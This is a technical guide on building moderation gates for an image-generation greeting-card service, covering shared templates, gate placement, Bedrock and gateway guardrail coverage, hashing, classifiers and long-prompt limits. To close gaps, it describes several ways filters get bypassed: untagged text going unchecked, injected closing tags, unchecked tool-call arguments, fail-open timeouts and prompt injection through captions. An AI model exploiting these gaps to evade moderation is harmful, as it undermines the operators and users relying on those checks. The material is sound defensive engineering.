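Checks at publication and at edit are more useful if the service locks versions, meaning that a published template never changes. If Ines edits a template, the service stores the result as version 2, which needs its own approval, and keeps version 1 unchanged. Each link leads to a particular version, so Tom gets the same template today that a friend recommended last week.

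The lock is of little use unless it covers everything the template relies on. If version 1 refers to "the Mardi Gras preset" by name, a designer can still change what version 1 produces by editing the preset. To prevent this, the service could copy the preset's wording into the version, along with any default values and reference pictures. It probably couldn't freeze a supplier's rewriter in the same way, which is another reason to keep the check when the template is used.

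The drawback of locking is that bad versions stay available. If Ines removes the elephant in version 2, old links still lead to version 1. The service therefore needs a way to withdraw a version for everyone, and should probably do this automatically when a policy change makes the version's approval outdated.

Companies don't always handle these details the same way for every kind of link. According to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, how shared content changes depends on the account, the workspace and the type of content. That page covers conversations and tasks, not prompt templates, but a developer listing inputs should still check each type of link separately.

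A service can also let the user read the whole template before running it. Tom would then notice the purple elephant in the corner, and could choose another template or report this one. If the service refused his request, he would also understand why. Template authors may object, since some put a lot of work into their prompts and would rather not give them away. A compromise is to keep the exact wording private but list what the template adds to the picture, here "a carnival background and a small purple elephant". Someone then has to check that the list is accurate.

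Showing a template's text protects people who don't want a forbidden picture, but only if they read it, and many won't. It also makes it easier for a customer who wants purple elephants to find a template that produces them. The page should display the text that the image model will receive, because showing the stored template without the rewriter's additions would falsely reassure users.

### Who should bear the penalty

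When the gate blocks an order from a shared template, the service has to decide whether to count it against the template's author, the user or neither. It can often find out whose text caused the block by running the gate twice more. First it keeps the template and replaces the user's answers with bland ones, such as "fox" and "a meadow". If the gate still blocks the result, the author wrote something forbidden. Then it puts the user's answers into a plain template, and if the gate blocks that, the user wrote something forbidden.

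The carnival template fails moderation with any animal, so the block should count against Ines. Tom, who saw only a box marked "animal", should get an apology and perhaps a different template. If Tom types "elephant painted purple" into a harmless template, the block should count against him.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a template reads "a purple {animal}" and Tom completes it with "elephant". Both extra runs find no violation, because elephants and purple foxes are both allowed. If Tom could see the word "purple", he chose the combination and has some responsibility for it. If the service hid the word from him, neither he nor the template's author knowingly asked for a purple elephant, and the fairest response is to block the picture and penalise nobody.

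A single block is weak evidence of wrongdoing. Most of the requests that the card service's gate blocks are innocent, so an automatic penalty after one block would mostly fall on people who had done nothing wrong. A pattern of blocks is more informative. If the gate blocks 300 of the 1,000 most recent runs of one template, compared with 50 for a typical template, somebody should review it. They might find hidden text, or they might find a harmless parade template that has become popular with users who want purple elephants, in which case its author deserves no penalty. The service also can't assume that a template's author and user are different people, since one person may hold two accounts.

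For each picture, the service should record the template's version, the template author's account, the user's account and the user's answers, so that it can trace a complaint about the picture to the right part of the request.

### What OpenAI has published about these features

OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 lists templates and shared prompts among the new features that give users more control. It also mentions added safeguards for new risks, but the only new risk it describes is that more realistic pictures could make more convincing deepfakes. It doesn't mention hidden template text, prompts that one person writes and another runs, or safeguards for either. Its test results are grouped by policy, such as violence or hate, so they don't show whether shared prompts do better or worse than typed ones.

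The general safeguards may well cover shared prompts. OpenAI says that a monitoring model checks all text and images that reach the image generation tool, and that another analysis considers input images and prompts together. If a shared prompt's fixed wording reaches the tool as ordinary text, the monitor checks it on every use, which is the one check a service can't omit. In that case, OpenAI had little reason to add a special filter for templates.

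OpenAI doesn't explain on its help page whether the person who opens a link to a shared prompt can read all of the wording, or whether the author can change it later. It directs people who see a bad image to its reporting guidelines and mentions no separate way to report a bad template. OpenAI writes in the card that it suspends accounts in some cases of continuing biological misuse, but it doesn't specify whose account that would be if one person wrote the prompt and another ran it.

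Images 2.6 followed on 4 November. OpenAI presented it as a release about animated GIFs, faster generation and more precise editing. It has its own system card. OpenAI's index of these documents, *Deployment safety*, summarises the card in one line as covering capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and image provenance, without mentioning templates, shared prompts or saved reference pictures. Developers handling shared templates can take one useful rule from OpenAI's published material, which is to check everything that reaches the image tool, but they will find little help there with version locking, visibility or penalties.

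### The card service's inventory

Suppose the card service's developers trace their calls on 10 June. They started with five form fields and find sixteen inputs in use, three of which need no further work. They also add a row for search results, which the service doesn't use, so that anyone who switches search on will notice that the gate isn't ready for it.

| Input | Who can edit it | Last check | Can the customer see it? | What to do |
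|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style, colour and animal choices | Customer, from a staff list | Every order | Yes | Nothing |
| Place and caption | Customer | Every order | Yes | Nothing |
| Colour of the month | Marketing staff | Never | Not until the picture arrives | Fill it in before the check |
| Fixed text of staff templates | Staff | 2 March, before an edit on 14 April | No | Check again; tie approval to the exact wording |
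| Fixed text and pictures in customers' templates | The template's author | At publication | No | Lock versions, show the text, check at every use |
| Wording behind each style | Designers | Never | Name only | Include it in the text sent to the gate |
| Exclusion prompt | Developers | Never | No | Send it to the gate with its own label |
| Saved preferences | Customer | Never | On the account page | Add them before the check |
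| Rewriter's instructions | Developers | 2 March | No | Review after every change |
| Rewriter's output | Nobody directly | Never | No | Check after rewriting |
| Uploaded photographs and any writing in them | Customer | Every order, without the prompt | Yes | Judge together with the prompt |
| Saved reference pictures | Customer | Day of upload | Name only | Check the picture at every use |
| Sketches, masks and comments | Customer | Never | Yes | Send to the gate with the picture and prompt |
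| Earlier cards and messages | Customer and image model | When first made or sent | Yes | Judge together with the new request |
| Size, strength and seed | Customer; software picks the seed | Range check on every order | All but the seed | Nothing |
| Supplier's strictness setting | Developers, and customers through the web request | Never | No | Set it on the server |
| Search results | Not in use | – | – | Connect to the gate before switching search on |

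## Deciding where the check sits and how much of the request it reads

The inputs in that inventory don't all exist at the same time, and a moderation gate can check only those that exist when it runs. Where the gate sits therefore limits what it can cover, however good the filter is.

### Four places for the gate

The earliest place to check a request is the order form in the customer's browser. A check there can read what customers type and pick, so it's a good way to tell honest customers, before they submit anything, that the service doesn't draw purple elephants. But it can't enforce that rule, because it runs on customers' own computers, and they can switch it off or send an order without opening the form. It also misses the template's fixed words, which the server adds later.

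The application server is the card service's own software, running on computers it controls. A check there can also read stored templates, presets, saved preferences and earlier cards. The server also has records of who wrote each piece, which the service needs to decide whether a block counts against Ines or Tom. However, developers may run the check when the order arrives, before later code fills in a default or calls the rewriter, and the check then misses those changes. Each application also needs its own gate. If the company opens a second site that prints mugs, its developers have to build the check again, and they may forget a field that the card team remembered.

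A gateway avoids that duplication. It is a program that passes calls from a company's applications to its model suppliers, so the company can set up one filter for both cards and mugs. The gateway receives a nearly final request, but in the supplier's format, where Ines's template and Tom's answer have become a single string. Unless the application also sends labels, the string doesn't show who wrote "purple". A gateway also checks only the calls that go through it, and a developer with a separate key to the supplier can accidentally bypass it.

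The last place for the check is directly before the model call, either in the function that sends the request or in the supplier's own service. A gate in that function reads the assembled prompt, which only the supplier can change afterwards, for example with its own rewriter. The drawback is that the customer, who has already waited for the rewriting, must also wait for the filter. LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails*, a help page for a widely used gateway, describes a way to save some of that time by running the check while the model works and holding back the response until the check finishes. An image service that does this pays for pictures it then discards, and a forbidden picture briefly exists on somebody's server, which may be unacceptable if the picture is illegal to possess.

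The check that decides whether a request goes ahead belongs in this last place, because the prompt can still change after any earlier approval. OpenAI seems to have made the same choice, as it describes a monitor that checks everything reaching its image tool. Earlier checks are still useful for quick feedback and for working out who wrote what.

### Which of Amazon Bedrock's checks apply to pictures

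A gate in the right place can still skip most of the prompt. Amazon Bedrock is a good example because its documentation is unusually explicit about what its filters leave out. Bedrock is an Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud service that gives developers access to models from many companies. Developers can attach a guardrail, a set of filters for the input and output, to a model call. Besides standard categories such as violence, a guardrail can include topics that the developer describes in a sentence, so the card service could add a topic for purple elephants.

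Much of the documentation concerns language models, so a developer has to work out which parts apply to images. AWS's *Block harmful images with content filters* explains that guardrails work with image generation models through the InvokeModel call, and names Titan Image Generator and Stability AI's models. The Titan example is out of date, because AWS's *Model lifecycle* gives 30 June 2026 as the end date for Titan Image Generator G1 v2. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* shows that Amazon's Nova Canvas was retired on 30 September. The Stability models are still available, and AWS's *Stability AI models* lists Stable Image Ultra, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Stable Image Core, along with services for editing existing images.

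The image filter is off until a developer selects it. It accepts only PNG and JPEG files of up to 4 MB and checks only the first 100 words of any text in a picture. Its categories are hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks, so a finished drawing of a purple elephant would pass. Some of Stability's editing services also work from sketches, masked areas or a reference style. AWS doesn't specify on its filter page whether the filter reads masks or sketches, so the card service would have to test that before relying on it.

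The size limit can also cause a coverage gap. If the service shrinks a large photograph for the filter but sends the original to the image model, the model may be able to read small writing that the filter cannot. As with downloaded pictures, the filter and the model should get the same copy.

A company whose image model runs somewhere else can still use these filters through ApplyGuardrail, a call that checks text and pictures without running a model. In June 2026, AWS added a similar call, InvokeGuardrailChecks, which needs less setup. According to *Concepts*, AWS's guide to that call, the newer call checks only text and offers no custom topics, so it couldn't enforce the purple elephant rule. It also only returns scores, so the application has to refuse the request itself.

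### Tags that limit what the filter reads

Developers can put tags around parts of an InvokeModel prompt to tell a Bedrock guardrail which parts to check. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* explains that the guardrail doesn't process text outside the tags. If the prompt has no tags, the guardrail processes all of it. AWS's examples are prompts for language models, but InvokeModel also calls image models, and a developer could easily tag image prompts the same way.

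Suppose the card service's developers decide that only typed text needs checking. With the real tags shortened to "check", the fox card becomes:

```
A watercolour card showing a red fox in [check]a snowy wood[/check],
with the words [check]Happy birthday Nora[/check]
```

The guardrail would process 31 of the sentence's 88 characters. If the next customer picks "purple" and "elephant" from the menus, the guardrail won't check either word because both are outside the tags. This gate covers slightly more of the request than the caption-only gate but still misses text that customers choose.

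By contrast, the prompt-attack filter, which looks for users who try to override a language model's instructions, does nothing on InvokeModel calls unless the prompt has tags. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that a developer's instructions can look just like an attack. "You are a banking assistant" is a normal instruction when the bank writes it, while "You are a chemistry expert" is suspicious when a customer does. The filter therefore needs the tags to separate the user's text from the developer's.

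A developer who wants both kinds of protection therefore needs two checks, one on the complete untagged prompt and another with the users' text tagged. The topic filter reads the whole prompt only when there are no tags, but the prompt-attack filter reads nothing without them. A service that sends its prompt straight to an image model may not need the tagged check, but one that uses a language model to rewrite the prompt first probably does.

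Each tag ends in a suffix of up to 20 letters and digits that the developer chooses, and AWS recommends a new random one for every request. A customer who learned a fixed suffix could type a closing tag inside the caption, and the guardrail would skip the rest of the caption. A new random suffix prevents this, but the guardrail still doesn't check untagged text, such as the word "purple" in a template's fixed wording.

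Tests can easily miss this. AWS offers partial checking only through its programming tools, not in the web console where developers try out prompts. The console may therefore block a sentence that the live application, which uses tags, lets through.

### What Bedrock skips in a conversation

Bedrock's Converse call is mainly for chat with language models. The call would be relevant to the card service if a language model rewrote the prompts or took orders by chat. A Converse request has a system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and a list of messages. Developers mark text for checking by putting it in a block named guardContent.

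AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* sets out four cases:

| | Some message text is marked | No message text is marked |
|---|---|---|
| **System prompt has marked text** | Checks only the marked text in both | Checks the marked text in the system prompt and all messages |
| **System prompt has no marked text** | Checks only the marked text in the messages | Checks all messages, but not the system prompt |

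Marking even one block therefore exempts every unmarked message, so a developer who marks the newest message to give it extra attention switches off the check on all the others. Some filters are an exception, since AWS notes that a word filter can still read unmarked text. The page also lists system prompts among the fields that guardrails evaluate, without repeating the condition about marking, so a developer who read only that list would wrongly conclude that system prompts are always checked.

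Suppose the system prompt tells the rewriter, "This month every animal is purple. Expand the customer's request into a detailed description." The customer writes "an elephant on a beach". The guardrail checks the customer's text but not the system prompt. If the rewriter replies in ordinary text, a guardrail on its output can still catch the purple elephant, because Bedrock checks text responses.

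That second chance disappears if the language model calls the image tool itself. It then writes the image prompt into the tool call's arguments, the values it passes to the tool. AWS lists those arguments among the fields that a Converse guardrail doesn't evaluate, along with tool descriptions and tool results. The purple elephant sentence would reach the image model unfiltered, even though the developers had attached a guardrail to the conversation. They need a separate check on the arguments, directly before the image call.

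Developers can detect skipped text in Bedrock by turning on tracing, which adds to the response the number of characters the guardrail checked and the total number. In AWS's own example, which marks a request for heavy metal songs for checking but not the instruction before it, the guardrail checked 39 of 72 characters. A service that expects to check everything could raise an alarm whenever the two numbers differ, although a character count can't reveal an unchecked image.

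### Taking the choice away from the application

With tags and marked blocks, the application's developer decides what the filter reads. A company's security team may prefer to decide that centrally. Since April 2026, administrators have been able to attach a guardrail to every Bedrock model call across an organisation's accounts and choose how much of the input it reads. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* describes two options. Comprehensive guarding checks everything, regardless of tags, and AWS calls it the safer default for anyone who doesn't want to rely on callers. Selective guarding checks what the application has tagged, and is meant for organisations that trust their developers to tag the right text.

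A prompt with user-editable fields calls for the Comprehensive setting, and an administrator may have to select it twice because AWS's *SelectiveContentGuarding* shows separate settings for user messages and system prompts. A team could choose Comprehensive for messages and still leave a template in the system prompt unchecked. Administrators can also include or exclude particular models. If they include only the language models and forget the image model, image requests go unchecked.

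The preview version had a setting called input_tags, with the values "honor" and "ignore". In *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (January 2026), AWS tells administrators to choose "ignore" so that member accounts can't use tags to get around the guardrail. The sample policy directly below that advice uses "honor". An administrator who copied the sample without reading the advice would have left applications able to bypass the guardrail with tags.

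Bedrock applies an enforced guardrail alongside the application's own, and the stricter one applies where they overlap. This also solves the tagging problem described above, since a central guardrail can read the whole prompt while the application's guardrail uses tags to look for prompt attacks. Neither guardrail covers a call to another supplier, so if the mug site buys its pictures directly from OpenAI, the company needs a different check there.

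### When it is safe to skip trusted text

AWS has sensible reasons for offering partial checks. A shorter input is quicker to check and costs less, because AWS charges by the amount of text. Filters also sometimes flag instructions the developer wrote. She et al. found that harmless passages can change a guard model's verdict, which is another reason to send less.

These reasons are strongest for long, fixed instructions to a language model. Suppose the rewriter's instructions are 12,000 characters long and a typical customer writes 60. Checking everything would process about 200 times as much text on every order, nearly all of it the same each time. If only developers can edit the instructions, and a reviewer has approved the current version under the current policy, checking them again may add little. Leaving them out also requires a rule that the customer's text can break by itself. A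 caption can break a rule against threats whatever the instructions contain, but the word "elephant" breaks a rule against purple elephants only if something else makes the elephant purple.

There is much less reason to skip part of the assembled image prompt. Skipping 57 of its 88 characters saves almost nothing and leaves the colour and the animal unchecked.

The reasons no longer hold once the "trusted" text contains a field that users can edit. This can happen gradually. A developer writes a system prompt that begins "Make a birthday card", and the team rightly treats it as trusted. Months later, a colleague changes "birthday" to {occasion} so that customers can order cards for weddings and retirements, and somebody types "purple elephant appreciation day". The typed words are now inside the trusted text, but the tags still surround only the old fields, and nobody rechecks them because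 the change caused no errors.

Shared templates have the same weakness from the start. Tom can't change the wording of Ines's template, but Ines is a customer too. AWS also gives search results from trusted documentation as an example of text that may not need checking, which is reasonable only if the company controls who can edit the documentation. The safest rule is for the gate to check any passage in which someone outside the company could have changed even one character since the last review.

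### How one line of configuration sets coverage

Gateways leave the same decision to whoever writes their configuration files. WSO2's *AWS Bedrock Guardrail* describes a gateway that can send requests to Bedrock's filters, and a setting called jsonPath picks out the part to send. One of its documented examples is:

```
jsonPath: "$.messages[-1].content"
```

The -1 selects the last message. Suppose the card service takes orders by chat, and a request to the language model contains three messages: "Everything on this card should be purple", "Draw a fox" and "Make it an elephant instead". The filter would receive only "Make it an elephant instead". WSO2's complete sample configuration uses 0, which selects the first message, so the filter would receive only the sentence about purple. If the developer leaves the setting empty, the gateway sends the filter the entire request. Both 0 and -1 would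 let the purple elephant through, because the filter would never receive the color and the animal together.

Other gateways offer similar choices. LiteLLM has an experimental setting that sends only the latest user message to the check, which it recommends for lower cost, less delay and fewer unintended blocks on older instructions. In agentgateway, a request guard reads the system prompt, the messages and the results of tool calls by default. A developer can add the arguments of tool calls through the `scope` setting, but agentgateway's *About guardrails* warns that the new value replaces the default list instead of extending it. Someone who writes only "ToolInput" to cover tool arguments therefore stops the guard from reading anything else.

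Some gateways have no setting for how much of a request their filters read. Databricks, a data and AI company, has a gateway in beta whose language-model filters always receive only the text of the last user message, without the system prompt, earlier messages or pictures. Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints* explains that this keeps the input small and the check fast, but warns that the filter can't detect patterns that span several messages. For requests in Google's Gemini format, the filter gets only the first part of that last message. If the card service put its instructions in the first part and the customer's words in a later one, the filter wouldn't receive the customer's words.

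Even a correctly configured gateway can send the moderation filter too little text. The release notes in Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails* record two faults that the company fixed in August and September 2026. Its gateway hadn't always followed the setting that chooses which text to inspect, and it had failed to extract prompts that arrived as the content type input_text.

All these products are built around language models, and a request to an image model may not be checked. In agentgateway, guards run only on types of traffic that carry a conversation. Traffic that the gateway just passes through has no guard, so if a team sent its image requests that way, the gateway would not check any of them.

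### One route to the image model

The simplest way to stop requests from bypassing the gate is to give the image model's key to a single piece of software that always runs the gate first. The card site, the mug site, automatic retries and employee previews then all have to get their pictures through that software, and so does any new feature, even if its developer forgets about the check. If each team had to call a shared filter itself, a team in a hurry might leave it out.

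This arrangement makes the gate a single point of failure, so the service should refuse the request if the filter crashes or takes too long. Databricks, agentgateway and WSO2 do this by default, although agentgateway and WSO2 let developers pass requests through instead. Databricks allows 15 seconds for each attempt and makes up to two attempts before it refuses. A greeting card can wait that long, and the service could also hold the order and try again later.

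Letting requests through when the filter fails creates a weakness that people can exploit, even if failures are rare. If the filter times out on one request in 1,000, a service with 10,000 requests a day lets ten through unchecked, and most of those will be harmless. But long prompts and large pictures take longer to check, so anyone who discovers this can use them to make an unchecked request much more likely.

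The gate also has to refuse requests when the filter works but has nothing it can read. LiteLLM by default blocks a request that includes a file Bedrock can't scan, such as a GIF or an image supplied only as a URL. But agentgateway doesn't call an outside filter if the request has no text within the chosen scope. An image gate should treat an empty input as an error, because every real image request contains something to check.

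Many gateways have a trial mode that records a filter's verdicts without enforcing them, which helps developers find wrong blocks before customers do. A filter left in this mode won't block the requests it flags. Products also differ in what they do when the filter itself fails in trial mode. Databricks lets the request through, while agentgateway refuses it unless the developer has changed the setting for failures. A team that moves from one product to the other might not expect the difference.

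### A fingerprint for the approved input

The service also needs proof that the image model receives what the filter approved. It can get this by comparing hashes, which is easier than comparing the full contents, since a request may include several large pictures and the gate and the model call may run on different computers. A hash is a short string calculated from a piece of data. With a standard method such as SHA-256, the same data always gives the same hash, while changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody has a practical way to make two different inputs share a hash.

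For each order, the software would:

1. Finish the whole request, including defaults, rewriting, exclusions, picture files, masks, size and seed.
2. Put everything in a fixed order and calculate its hash.
3. Run the filter on that request and, if it passes, store the hash with the version of the policy.
4. Calculate the hash again from the data that is about to go to the image model, and send it only if the gate has stored the same hash under the current policy.

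Suppose the filter approves a request for a grey elephant, the image model is busy, and the software tries again an hour later. If the retry fetches the colour of the month and gets purple, the hash changes and the service blocks the request. If nothing has changed, the hash matches and the retry doesn't need another check. Only the gate should be able to store hashes, since otherwise a faulty application could approve its own requests. The hash also has to cover the picture files, not just their web addresses.

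A matching hash doesn't prove that the filter read the whole request. If tags hide 57 of the 88 characters from the filter, the hash of the complete sentence will still match.

The service should calculate one hash for the complete request, not one for each piece. LiteLLM has an option that stores a hash for every passage that has passed the filter in a conversation and skips those passages when they appear again. This avoids a lot of repeated checking, but LiteLLM advises against it for policies that require judging new text together with earlier text. The purple elephant rule is one such policy, since "purple" and "elephant" could each have an approved hash.

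## Judging each field and the assembled prompt

A matching hash proves that the image model received the request the filter approved, but not that the filter was right to approve it. When an order has several fields, the gate also has to turn several verdicts into one decision. On the card service, the procedure could look like this:

```
gate(order):
    fields = normalise(order.fields)
    flags = []
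    for each field in fields:
        result = check_field(field)
        if result is "never allowed": refuse the order
        if result is "suspicious": add the field to flags

    sentence = normalise(assemble(order.template, fields))
    prompt = normalise(rewrite(sentence))
    if prompt is over the length limit: rewrite it shorter, or refuse

    verdict = check_whole(prompt, order.pictures)
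    if verdict is "unsure", or is "allow" and there are flags:
        verdict = review(prompt, order.pictures, sentence, flags)

    if verdict is "allow": store the hash and send the request
    otherwise: refuse the order
```

A crash, a timeout or an answer that the software can't read falls under "otherwise", so the order stops.

Normalising text means converting words that look the same to the same characters. A customer who copies "elephant" from a PDF may also paste a hidden hyphen left over from a line break inside the word. The word still looks normal on the form, but a word-list check for "elephant" won't find it. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, defines conversions that merge many duplicate forms, and the service can delete hidden hyphens itself.

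The image model has to receive the cleaned text, since otherwise the gate would check one prompt and send another. This limits how much cleaning is safe. Converting text to lower case helps with word-list matching, but it would print Nora's name as "nora". Deleting all invisible characters would spoil Persian captions, because some of those characters control how letters join. The service can make a second, more heavily cleaned copy for the word list alone, provided that a match in that copy can only count against an order.

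The field checks run early because they take little compute, can all run at once, and may avoid an unnecessary rewrite. They also show whose words caused a problem. The whole-prompt check then covers the final text and any pictures, so an order with a photograph needs a model that accepts both text and images.

### A classifier or a written policy

Any of these checks could be a word list, a safety classifier or a language model that applies a written policy. Recent tests give some reason not to treat the result of a ready-made word list or classifier as final.

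Tests can overstate how well word lists work. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a collection of prompts for testing image models, reports that a keyword list detected its risky prompts with 92.9% accuracy. But for political figures, logos and cartoon characters, the researchers took the keywords from those same prompts. Such a list may do much worse on new orders, and a score on risky prompts doesn't measure how many innocent ones it would block.

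Released classifiers did poorly in a larger comparison. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, set each method's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of 300 harmless prompts. They measured recall on eight collections of prompts for nudity or violence, some of them written to get past filters. A separate test used 1,600 harmless prompts that closely resemble forbidden ones, with each method either as released or adapted on 200 similar prompts.

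| Method | Average recall, with 5% of ordinary harmless prompts flagged | Harmless near misses wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| NSFW Text Classifier | 25% | 38% |
| Latent Guard | 40–43% | 14–16% |
| GuardT2I | 40–42% | 26–33% |
| CSTI | 92–96% | 5–8% |

CSTI, the researchers' own method, reads the image model's internal activity during the first 15 of 50 drawing steps, then decides whether to stop. It isn't really a prompt check, and a service that buys its pictures from a supplier can't use it. The other three methods date from 2022 to 2024, so newer classifiers may well do better. Still, the oldest of them caught only 11% of the nudity prompts in a collection from real use. The last column is especially worrying for the card service, where customers routinely order near misses such as a grey elephant in lavender.

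Training a classifier on the service's own policy seems to help. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InGuard*, tested classifiers on 10,000 prompts covering pornography, gore and five protected cartoon characters. The better of two compact language models correctly graded 91% of prompts on pornography, 94% on gore and 97% on characters. It wrongly flagged 8% of harmless prompts, compared with 13% for the other model.

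The researchers' own classifier reuses the image model's text encoder, the part that turns the prompt into numbers. Across five image models, it graded 93% to 94% of prompts correctly on pornography, 95% to 96% on gore and 98% to 99% on characters, with false alarm rates of 4% to 7%. It also covers anything a rewriter added, because it works from the same encoded text that guides the picture. But it averages the encoding over the whole prompt, so a few forbidden words in a long description may have little effect on the result. The training and test prompts came from the same process, so accuracy on live orders could be lower.

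That test included characters that merely look like protected ones, such as "a round blue robot animal without ears", which the filter was supposed to allow. Similar cases are worth including in other tests.

A language model with a written policy needs fewer examples, but somebody has to write the policy well. In a user study for *Moderator* (2024), a system for setting context-based rules on image models, participants wrote policies for four tasks and had 10 harmful and 10 harmless prompts per task for testing them. One participant liked being able to target specific cases without making a rule too broad. The card service could keep a similar set of test orders with its policy and run them after every edit.

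The card service should probably run a classifier on every order and use a language model for the doubtful ones. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar arrangement on almost all major social platforms, with classifiers as the first line and humans reviewing edge cases and appeals. The paper also warns that handing the edge cases to a language model can weaken a community's influence over its own rules. This matters less for a shop than for a forum, but the card service should still have a person read appeals, because customers will come up with cases the policy doesn't mention.

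### Labels, and captions that read like instructions

The language model can receive the assembled prompt as one plain sentence or with each field labelled. Labels identify the caption, which matters if the policy allows something as lettering but not as a drawing. For example, an order for a fox card with the caption "Happy purple elephant day" may be acceptable even if a drawing of a purple elephant is not. Labels also separate what the customer wants left out of the image from what they want in it.

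But the image model never receives those labels. It may treat the caption as part of the scene and draw an elephant, so a check that trusts the labels too much will pass orders that go wrong. It's safer to send both versions:

```
{
  "final_prompt": "A watercolour card showing a red fox ...",
  "colour": "red",
  "animal": "fox",
  "place": "a snowy wood",
  "caption": "Happy purple elephant day"
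}
```

A classifier trained on ordinary prompts should get only the plain final prompt, because the labels would be unlike anything in its training data.

Another problem is that a language model may obey the customer text it is given. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* describes prompt injection as an attack that exploits untrusted text joined into a model's input to make the model carry out unintended instructions. A customer could also cause this by accident. Someone congratulating a friend on a mortgage might choose the caption "Approved!", and a badly built check might take that word as the verdict.

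Several precautions make this less likely. The policy goes in the developer's instructions, and the order goes in a separate message as data, in a format such as the one above. Software that writes this format escapes any quotation marks inside a caption so that they can't end the field early. The instructions tell the model to treat everything in the data as material to judge. The model has no tools and may answer only "allow", "block" or "unsure". These precautions can still fail, because a language model takes in instructions and data as one stream of text.

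A classifier that only outputs a label is harder to divert. Llama Prompt Guard 2 labels text "benign" or "malicious" and needs no instructions. But it detects attacks on language models, so it would pass a polite request for a purple elephant. It should run before the rewriter and the policy check, in addition to the content filter.

The rule that unreadable answers count as refusals can greatly affect how many harmful requests a gate stops. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested guard models on harmful requests that followed long runs of example conversations. One model was scored as catching only 10.6% of them, but it had given unreadable answers to another 88.1%, which the researchers counted as misses. A gate that refused those requests too would have stopped almost all of them. It would also have refused some harmless requests, since a few of the models gave unreadable answers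 to harmless texts when the input was very long.

### Prompts that are too long for the filter

Every filter has a limit on how much text it can accept. Llama Prompt Guard 2 accepts 512 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That is roughly 380 English words, so a rewriter that expands the fox card to 400 words may exceed the limit. The text classifiers from Sightengine, a commercial moderation service, accept up to 10,000 characters, according to its *What is the maximum text length?* LiteLLM's *Azure Content Safety Guardrail* gives the same limit for Microsoft's Azure service.

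Software differs in how it handles text past the limit. Meta advises developers to split a longer prompt and scan the pieces in parallel, and LiteLLM's gateway automatically splits prompts for Azure. Other programs drop the excess without warning. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, studied a filter with a component that reads only the first 256 tokens. In one test, where each input was a passage followed by a question and an answer, the cutoff removed the question and answer from every input longer than 1,000 tokens. A greeting card's caption comes last in the prompt, so a similar cutoff could remove it.

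The real limit can also be lower than the documented one. *Groundedness Detection Character Limit Documentation/API Discrepancy*, a forum post from March (J C, 2025), describes a different Azure check with a stated limit of 7,500 characters. The check returned a wrong result starting at 751 characters but gave no error message until 7,501. This is one user's report about a preview version, but a developer who relied on error messages would have missed the fault.

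Filters get worse well before they reach the limit, so staying under it doesn't solve the problem. Chen and colleagues hid short harmful texts in harmless Wikipedia passages and ran 15 guards on them, counting strict and loose settings of two models separately. Average recall fell from about 73% when the whole input had 256 words to 61% at 1,024 words and 23% at 32,768. Llama Guard 4 lost more than half of its recall by 1,024 words, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies a written policy, lost two percentage points.

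The main cause was dilution. Between the shortest and longest inputs, recall fell by 51 points when the researchers added Wikipedia text, but by only 18 points when they filled the same length with copies of the harmful text. In the card service, 400 words about paper grain can therefore weaken the check on a six-word caption, even if the filter reads all of them.

Splitting the text reverses the dilution because each piece is short. Chen and colleagues cut inputs into separate segments of 64 to 512 words and counted the input as unsafe if the guard flagged any segment. They also kept the verdict on the complete input, so splitting could add a block but never remove one. The average score of six guards across five test sets rose by 22 points when they chose segment lengths to suit each guard and input length. One guard that already performed well on long texts did not improve.

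Splitting also brings back the problem with per-field checks. If a long description opens with "everything in this picture is purple" and mentions an elephant 300 words later, each segment is harmless on its own. In Ronchetti's results, scoring long prompts every 256 tokens and averaging the two highest scores improved the detection of harmful content from 0.72 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The harmful topic ran through the entire prompt in that data, so almost any segment was enough to detect it. The same change lowered the score from 0.61 to 0.56 on a task where the filter had to decide whether an answer agreed with a passage. Detecting the purple elephant is more like this second task, because it depends on two parts of the text at once.

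Overlapping the pieces helps a little. F5's *Prompt Guard*, the documentation for a gateway component, describes overlapping chunks of up to 512 tokens and warns that smaller ones might miss important context. If 256-token chunks overlap by 64 tokens, two words up to 64 tokens apart always share a chunk, but words 256 or more tokens apart never do.

Another option is to judge a language model's summary of the prompt. A summary can bring "purple" and "elephant" back together. But the image model doesn't receive the summary, and a summary of a 400-word prompt may well leave out the small elephant in the corner. The summary can therefore justify blocking a request but not allowing one.

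An image service should usually cap the length of the prompt. A greeting card doesn't need 2,000 words of description. The service can limit each typed field on the form, tell the rewriter to stay under 200 words, and measure the result with the filter's own token counter before the check. The cap will annoy some customers, and a tool for illustrators might need a higher one, with the filter checking overlapping chunks as well as the whole prompt. The service should set the cap at a length where its own filter still performs well, which may be far below the documented maximum. Guard developers have begun to test their models on long inputs. *AprielGuard* (2025), for example, describes a test set of long reports and conversations in which the harmful content may be sparse or spread out.

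### What nine checks do to innocent orders

Every additional check is another chance to block someone who did nothing wrong. If each of n checks wrongly flags a share p of allowed orders, any flag blocks the order, and the errors are independent, then the gate wrongly blocks

1 − (1 − p)^n

of them. With eight field checks and one whole-prompt check, each with a false positive rate of 0.5%, that is 1 − 0.995^9, or 4.4%. A single check would wrongly block 0.5%. Out of 10,000 innocent orders, the service would refuse about 440 instead of 50.

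The errors won't be independent. The checks often apply the same classifier to the same words, so if the field check wrongly flags a caption, the whole-prompt check will often flag it too. The total would be 0.5% if all nine checks always erred on the same orders, and 4.5% if no two ever did. The independent figure is close to the worst case, and the real one is lower. Measuring it requires running the complete gate on a few thousand innocent orders.

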